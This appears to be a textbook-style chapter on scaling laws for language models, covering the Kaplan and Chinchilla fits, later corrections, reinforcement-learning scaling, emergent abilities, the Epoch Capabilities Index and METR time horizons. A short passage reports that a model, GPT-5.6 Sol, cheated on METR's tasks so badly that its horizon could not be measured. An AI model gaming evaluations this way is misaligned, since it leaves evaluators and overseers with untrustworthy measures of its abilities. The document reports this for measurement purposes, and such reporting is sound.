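| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% |
| Training compute | 0.050 | 11% |

The laws for parameters and tokens apply only when the other quantity is plentiful. The law for compute assumes that the developer divides it between a larger model and more data in the best way. The 11% then comes directly from the exponent:

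10^(−0.05) = 0.891

Kaplan's formula gives a loss of 2.66 for 1 petaflop/s-day of compute, 2.37 for 10 and 2.11 for 100. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by a little less than the one before. Halving the loss would take 2^(1 ÷ 0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. At a growth rate of 5× a year, that increase would take between eight and nine years.

The shape of a transformer had little effect on its loss, and one with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The kind of network mattered more. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. The law therefore describes how loss falls with compute for one method, and the relationship can differ for another.

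Developers focused most on the advice about how to divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3, published a few months later, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Gopher, which DeepMind announced in 2021, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on no more tokens than GPT-3.

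### Chinchilla

Gopher's developers then asked whether training a smaller model on more text would have been a better use of the same compute. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They analysed the results in three ways.

One analysis compared the training curves of all the models and picked the lowest loss for every amount of compute. Another fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Models that were too small for their budget lacked capacity, and models that were too large saw too few tokens, so the best size lay at the bottom of a valley between them. The remaining analysis fitted one formula to the final losses:

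L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E estimates the loss of a perfect model. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on limited data. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

In all three analyses, the best model size grew roughly as the square root of compute. The exponents were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, well below Kaplan's 0.73. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make both the model and the data about three times as large.

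To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times the data. The formula gives these losses for the two models:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute by the rule of six | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
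| Loss from limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| **Total loss** | **1.99** | **1.94** |

The rule of six slightly underestimates Gopher's compute. Hoffmann's more detailed count gives 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so Chinchilla did not outperform Gopher by using more compute. Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data, and shrinking the model raised the loss much less than the extra tokens lowered it.

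Chinchilla did better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and on most of the other tests. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles was 7.16, compared with 7.75 for Gopher. Part of the improvement may have come from a newer training algorithm, or from test material that appeared in Chinchilla's much larger training set. DeepMind also compared only one pair of large models. But in a smaller test with 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the best size according to Hoffmann's method, also beat one with 4.7 billion, close to the best size according to Kaplan's.

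Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Smaller models also cost less to run per token. Chinchilla, for example, needs about a quarter of Gopher's compute for each token it reads or writes. A company that expects many users may therefore train a small model on many more than 20 tokens per parameter.

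### Why the two teams disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed Kaplan's learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run (the decay). Kaplan's team used one long schedule for all its runs, so a model that had seen only a small part of the data had not yet benefited from the decay. Hoffmann's team thought this made short runs look worse than they should have.

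Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They first reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed the set-up step by step. The table gives the exponent for the best model size on two collections of web text. Correcting for batch size lowered Kaplan's own figure from 0.88 to 0.73.

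| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and other settings for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The largest change came from counting the compute used by the last layer, which gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this layer out, which made little difference for large models but missed roughly 90% of the compute in the smallest ones.

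The warmup was also too long for small models. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, as many as some of them should have seen in their whole training. They therefore trained on more data than was best, which made the ideal model size look too small at low compute. As a result, the fitted line rose too steeply from small models to large ones. The batches, of about half a million tokens each, were also too large for small models, which trained for only a few hundred steps.

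Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run lowered the loss but changed the exponent by only about 0.03. Hoffmann's team was right about how to divide the compute, but its explanation for Kaplan's different answer was mostly wrong.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reached a similar conclusion without training any new language models. It used Hoffmann's formula to simulate models as small as Kaplan's and left the embeddings out of the parameter count, as Kaplan had. The resulting exponent was close to Kaplan's 0.73. Kaplan's measurements were thus largely compatible with Hoffmann's law, and the mistake was to extend a slope measured on small models to models hundreds of times larger.

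### What the 2024 re-analysis corrected

The published constants in Hoffmann's formula implied that a model with Chinchilla's compute should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although the paper's other two analyses gave about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI investigated this discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a chart in Hoffmann's paper.

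They found two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical run of 100 billion tokens. More importantly, the software that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, because Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors of the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers small enough to trigger the program's stopping rule. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this.

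The early stop also explained why the paper gave an implausibly narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent of the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

The table compares the fits. The losses in the last two columns are calculated from the constants.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Gopher | Chinchilla |
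|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann, with less rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.97 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

The new constants imply an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, so all three analyses now agree. To see why, suppose a developer with a fixed budget makes the model 1% larger and uses 1% less data. The loss from limited size falls by α% of its value, and the loss from limited data rises by β% of its value. At the best division of the budget, these changes cancel. For Chinchilla, the corrected fit gives 0.3478 × 0.0815 = 0.028 for size and 0.3658 × 0.0752 = 0.028 for data. With the published constants, the figures are 0.028 and 0.046, which wrongly suggests that Chinchilla needed more data.

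The correction also raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82, which leaves less to gain from scaling. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the floor in the published fit, but 0.16 above it in the corrected one. If compute grows tenfold and the developer divides it well between model size and training data, the part above the floor shrinks by about a third. The total loss falls less than 3%, from 1.97 to 1.92. Kaplan's 11% therefore fits the much smaller models his team measured, but is too high for models near the floor. The exact floor remains uncertain because no one has trained a model close enough to measure it directly.

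*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later altered Hoffmann's analysis and found that the advice on dividing compute, to increase model size and data together, still held. Every check so far has supported this advice, although the constants changed a lot between fits.

### Predicting GPT-4's loss

Researchers can fit a curve to finished runs fairly easily by adjusting the formula until it matches. Predicting a much larger run before it ends is a harder test. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known case. The company fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run.

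OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data. The final loss was very close to the predicted curve. Extrapolating over a factor of 10,000 left a lot of room for error, so the close match is strong evidence that the law held for OpenAI's method over that range. The result is hard for outsiders to check, because OpenAI announced the prediction only after the run and did not disclose the model's size, data or compute.

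The accuracy depended on OpenAI's training methods as well as the formula. OpenAI had designed these methods to behave the same way at every scale, because tuning the settings of a run as large as GPT-4 by trial and error was not feasible. Porian's results show that settings suited to only one size of model can bend the line and change its slope.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

These scaling laws describe pretraining. Reinforcement learning (RL) now takes a large share of some models' training compute, and researchers have only recently begun to find laws for it. RL has no natural equivalent of pretraining loss, so they usually measure the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem. The pass rate can't rise above 100%, so a power law fits it poorly over a long training run.

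Khatri and colleagues used an S-shaped curve instead, in a study that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^s)

C is the RL compute, M is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. With s = 2, close to the value for their best method, the model has made 80% of the gain when C = 2M and 94% when C = 4M. After that, more compute adds very little unless the developer can raise the model's maximum performance.

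They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 45,000. These predictions extended to two or three times the computation used for the fit, compared with 10,000 times for GPT-4. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

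RL methods differed in their performance ceilings, unlike the designs that Hestness's team compared. Doing the last layer's calculations with 32-bit numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Three repeats of the best method gave ceilings within about two percentage points of one another, so the nine-point gain was probably not chance. Some methods that did well with little compute fell behind with more, so a developer who picks an RL method from a short test can make the wrong choice.

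The results of reinforcement learning also depend on the size of the starting model. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. Larger models generally learned more from the same compute, but the advantage levelled off. The 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one at first, because it could do more training steps with the same compute.

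Results in one subject may not apply to another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Fitted curves also predicted later results more reliably in some subjects than in others.

Scaling laws can be extrapolated further for video games because small networks can learn the games with little computing power. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents at Google DeepMind on two games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score was hard to extrapolate because points do not accumulate evenly as an agent learns. So they compared agents in pairs on the same game levels, counted the higher score as a win, and calculated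 Elo ratings, as in chess.

Elo rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with that advantage wins about four times out of five. The law predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times the compute of those it was fitted to. The largest agent set a record on Craftax.

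Even so, Zheng and colleagues argue that not every RL environment has a scaling law. In Craftax, the best network size did not rise steadily with compute, and the smooth overall trend hid this. Their largest run also used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, about as much as GPT-1. There is still much less published evidence for RL on frontier language models than for pretraining.

### Where the fits fail

A fit can fail even for ordinary language models if the developer trains them in a new way. If every model used for a fit was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, size and data always rose together, so the results give little information about the separate effect of each. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to models with near-ideal ratios of tokens to parameters and used them to predict the loss of models with other ratios. On average,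 Hoffmann's formula explained 78% of the variation in loss and Kaplan's only 50%. Such poor predictions are a practical problem for companies that train small models on unusually large amounts of text.

The accuracy of the predictions also depends on the form of the equation. Hoffmann's formula adds the effects of limited model size and limited data as if they were independent. *Skaling* (2026) fitted it to runs that used less compute, then tested it on 112 that used more. For models with near-ideal ratios of data to size, the average error was 3.47%. By comparison, the formula's predicted losses for Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 3%. A version that lets the effects of size and data interact, as Kaplan's original formula did, had an average error of 0.60% across all the ratios.

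Some results do not follow a power law. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to recommend films. When the researchers added each film's genre to the input text, the model performed worse and its performance curve no longer fitted a power law. They suspect the model was too small to use the extra text, which made its input about 30% longer, and expect such cases to be rare.

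*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) studies a task where progress comes late. A small network is given 40 binary digits and must learn whether the sum of four specific digits is odd or even, without being told which four. Its loss does not visibly fall for the first few hundred training steps, so a straight line through those early results would predict no progress, although the network later learns the task. A more flexible formula extrapolated the curve accurately, but each data point was an average over more than 100 networks, and no company can train a frontier model 100 times to get such clean measurements.

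Kaplan and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that their laws would eventually contradict each other. If data grows only as C^0.27, where C is training compute, the law for data implies that the loss can fall no faster than about C^(−0.03). The law for compute predicts a faster fall, as C^(−0.05), so its predicted loss would end up lower than the data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, but warned that the figure could be ten times higher or lower. Training Grok 4 took almost 600 times as much compute as their estimate.

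If data grows as the square root of compute, as Hoffmann advised, the contradiction largely disappears, because the law for data then allows the loss to fall as C^(−0.0475), nearly as fast as the law for compute predicts. The limit that Kaplan's team expected was thus partly a result of training on too little text, which shows that a law can fit every measurement and still be wrong at larger scales.

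### Theory and abilities

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws. They suggested that the exponents might reflect how many distinct features a model has to learn, but did not test this. According to *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), later theory could explain why error falls as a power of scale, but not why it levels off.

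No accepted theory yet lets a developer calculate the exponents for a new method or data set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, says that a fitted power law does not by itself identify the mechanism behind it. It recommends judging a law by how well it predicts runs that were not used to fit it. By that standard, the laws for pretraining are useful engineering tools, with GPT-4 as the clearest success, but each law must be tested again when the data, the method or the scale changes.

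The laws also predict the average loss over all kinds of text. The same fall in loss could come from slightly better guesses about common words or from a new ability to do arithmetic, and the formula does not distinguish between them. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on most of a set of programming problems but reported that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

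## Does lower prediction error mean more useful abilities?

Among models trained in the same way, those with lower loss usually do better on other tasks too, but task scores improve less smoothly than loss. The score on a task, which is what users notice, can stay near zero while loss falls steadily, and then rise most of the way to 100% with the next tenfold increase in compute. To track progress over many years, researchers now combine many tests into one index or measure the length of the tasks a model can complete.

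### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. The company had trained it only to predict text, but it could attempt other tasks if the prompt led up to them. It correctly answered 4.1% of a set of real questions that people had typed into Google. GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters, got 14.6% right under similar conditions and 29.9% when the prompt included solved examples, a method called few-shot prompting.

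Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes on 300 billion tokens each, so the comparison shows the effect of a larger model and more compute with the same amount of data. The smallest model in the table is about the size of GPT-2. The other two took roughly 10 and 130 times as much compute to train. The losses come from a power law the team fitted to its training runs, and the scores are for few-shot prompts.

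| | 1.3 billion parameters | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.19 | 1.97 | 1.73 |
| Trivia questions | 32% | 58% | 71% |
| Two-digit addition | under 10% | about half | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | under 10% | 80% |

The loss fell by 10% and then by 12%. Trivia scores rose both times, but accuracy on three-digit addition stayed below 10% until the largest model.

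GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums. Brown and colleagues searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. It still got only a quarter of four-digit additions and 9% of five-digit ones right. On some tasks the extra compute did not help. When GPT-3 had to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

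### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, and it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until it reached about 10²³. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3–5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, beat chance on the word-meaning task that GPT-3 had failed.

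If useful abilities can appear without warning, dangerous ones might too. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

probability of a fully correct answer = p¹⁰

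| Accuracy per digit | Fully correct ten-digit answers |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Raising per-digit accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 is a large improvement, but the model still gets nearly nine in ten sums wrong. The smaller increase from 0.8 to 0.95 then raises the share of sums it gets right by 49 percentage points.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, and the jumps became smooth curves. With more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, over 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two scoring rules. One accepts only an exact answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. The team also produced apparent jumps in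 image networks by choosing a strict enough rule.

This explains the shape of many curves, but an all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a bank can't use a total with one wrong digit in ten. To predict when the whole answer will become reliable, a developer also needs measurements of accuracy per digit and how fast it rises, not just the knowledge that it rises smoothly. Wei and colleagues had already seen that small models gave the correct answers more probability well before their scores rose, but noted that this did not let them predict when the scores would rise sharply.

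Multiple-choice questions are harder to explain this way, because the answer is short and doesn't require a long chain of correct digits. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found in 2024 that the score depends on the probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. A model may raise the correct option from 20% to 30%, which lowers the loss on the correct answer, and still get the question wrong because another option has risen to 35%.

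Later studies disagree about how predictable abilities are. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared about 100 public models and found that several supposedly sudden abilities followed an S-shaped curve, which they could fit to weaker models and extend to stronger ones. But in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found smooth and predictable improvement in only 39% of the cases they examined. Finer scoring removes many of the jumps, but predicting a particular ability is still much harder than predicting the loss.

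### Perplexity as a predictor of behaviour

A large model with little training can have the same loss as a smaller one trained for longer. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such models also behave alike. The study used Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and examined copies saved at many points during training. On 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, models with the same perplexity, a measure calculated from the loss, had similar scores whatever their size. Perplexity predicted a model's behaviour better than size or training compute did.

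The saved copies also showed differences between models that the average loss does not reveal. Early in training, models of every size learned to give more probability to grammatical sentences, including ones with false content. Only the larger models later learned to give the false sentences less probability.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. On MMLU and some other tests, their models scored at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Models of different sizes began to improve at the same loss. The turning point remained under scoring rules that give partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain every jump.

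Both experiments compared models that had learned from the same kind of data and divided text into tokens in the same way. Losses for different companies' models are not directly comparable, because a model that uses longer tokens has a harder prediction to make at each step. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at mathematics without making it better at predicting web pages. Comparing models from different developers and years therefore requires giving them all the same tests.

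### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test does not last long enough for this. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, which means that the best models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks of different difficulty. It gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and assumes that

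expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score 27%, one with 150 should score 73%, and one with 170 should score 95%. Another 20 points of ability would raise the score only to 99%, so the benchmark gives little information about abilities above 170.

Software finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores. If several models take both an old test and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is. A model from 2022 and one from 2026 can then appear on the same scale even if they share no tests. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

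Epoch AI chose the units arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its November 2026 dashboard shows the best score rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so at that pace the best score would have reached about 167 by November 2026.

The index also shares the faults of its tests. Developers can train towards well-known benchmarks, making their models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Developers may also publish only their best results, so Epoch AI runs some tests itself and takes other results from independent rankings. A specialised model can get a low score even if it is excellent in its own field. Adding new results can also slightly change the scores of old models.

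Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this. It compares the index to IQ and argues that no existing measure of AI has equal steps in the way that a thermometer does. A different formula from the one above could rank the models in the same order with different gaps between them, so the ECI is better for ranking models than for measuring how much more capable one is than another.

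### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar unit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR first estimates how long an expert needs for each task, mostly in software and research. The model then attempts each one, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. The curve can be written as

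odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. If β is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model should complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, and a 12-hour horizon does not mean that it can be trusted with every 12-hour task.

On the first version of METR's scale, the horizons were 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 9 seconds for GPT-3. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives figures for later models.

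| Model | Release | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. The ECI implies a similar pace: when Epoch AI launched it, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both measures draw heavily on programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that the measures that have risen faster since 2024, including these two, are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these subjects are easy to check automatically, which makes the subjects well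 suited to reinforcement learning.

The figures for the newest models are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so there were few failures to show where its limit was. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks, it acknowledged that few of them were still too hard for the latest models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

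Cheating made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to measure. In June 2026, METR got a horizon of 11 hours when it counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

### Errors in the human times

How long the tasks take people is also uncertain. Only a few people attempt each task, some of them fail, and METR has to estimate the time for some tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the tasks take people twice as long as METR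 thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example because METR gave harder tasks to better programmers. The blogger did not have the data to test this.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, while outside this range difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the rise in time horizon from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range, so the gain in ability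 was probably smaller than the tenfold increase suggests.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's original tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences: a program can score every task, no other people or AI agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin also points out that no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of the tasks. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and METR found that success was rising about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones.

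METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential, but models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as borderline above its bar for this kind of work, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

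Data from inside AI companies show an even larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined how often models completed the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google gave them. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes long at Google. Horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

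Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Even after correcting for the full factor of ten, the estimates would be three to four times too long. OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. A 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much of an employee's day a model could take over, but the growth of that horizon is good evidence that models are improving at well-defined technical work.

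### Training compute and test scores

Training compute predicts a model's average score over many tests fairly well, but its score on a single test much less well. Owen (2024), of Epoch AI, measured this in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* by fitting curves to models with less compute and predicting the scores of models with ten times as much. The predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks. Sudden gains on different tasks come at different amounts of compute, so they partly even out in an average.

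Ruan and colleagues reduced the benchmark scores of the public models they studied to a few underlying abilities. Within each family of models, these abilities rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The lines differed between families because some developers got better results from the same compute.

The relationship is harder to measure for the leading models. When it introduced the ECI, Epoch AI noted that figures for training compute are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Estimating compute from benchmark scores doesn't help, because such estimates already assume the relationship. Scores can also start rising faster without faster growth in compute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025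 as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

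## How much of the progress is due to compute?

According to the best available estimate, compute accounts for 60–95% of the improvement in how well language models predicted text between 2012 and 2023, and better algorithms (network designs and training methods) and better data account for the rest. But many of the algorithmic gains appeared only because compute grew at the same time, so the contributions of compute and algorithms are hard to separate.

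The effects of compute, data and algorithms are hard to separate because developers usually changed all three together. GPT-3 was much larger than the language models of 2012, learned from more text, and used a kind of network that did not exist then. Researchers usually attribute the gains from more text to compute, because training on it takes more compute, and the gains from better text to algorithms, because it improves a model at the same compute.

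### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If reaching a loss of 2.0 took 8 × 10²² FLOP in 2020 but only 10²² in 2022, efficiency rose 8-fold in two years, doubling every eight months. If the leading developer also used 16 times as much actual compute in 2022, its effective compute, meaning the amount it would have needed to get the same performance with the 2020 methods, grew 8 × 16 = 128-fold.

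A 128-fold increase in effective compute is seven doublings. Four came from compute and three from efficiency, so compute accounted for 4/7, or 57%, of the increase. This percentage doesn't measure compute's share of the growth in what a model can do.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained newer image networks until they were as accurate as AlexNet. AlexNet needed about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012, and the most efficient network in 2019 needed about 10¹⁶. This 44-fold reduction means that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would have become only 11 times faster over the same period.

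The newer networks needed fewer passes through the training images and less arithmetic for each image. The measured gain also depends on how efficiently the team trained AlexNet. It would have been 30-fold if AlexNet had made 62 passes through the data instead of about 90.

This is a direct experiment, so it is good evidence that algorithms improved. But it measures how much less computing power is needed to reach an old result, and does not show how much algorithms contributed to the much better results of later networks.

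### The split for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that contribution for 231 language models. They fitted a formula to the models' results on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. The formula is based on Hoffmann's scaling law, but each parameter and token counts for more in a newer model:

effective parameters = parameters × e^(g × years)

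The growth rate g measures how fast methods improved. Tokens have their own growth rate, and software finds the values that best fit the results.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% range of 2 to 22 months. That range corresponds to efficiency growing between 1.5× and 64× a year, although they doubt the fastest rates. Their central estimate implies that efficiency grew 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. Measured in powers of ten, efficiency contributed 4.3 and compute 6, so compute accounted for 58% of the progress.

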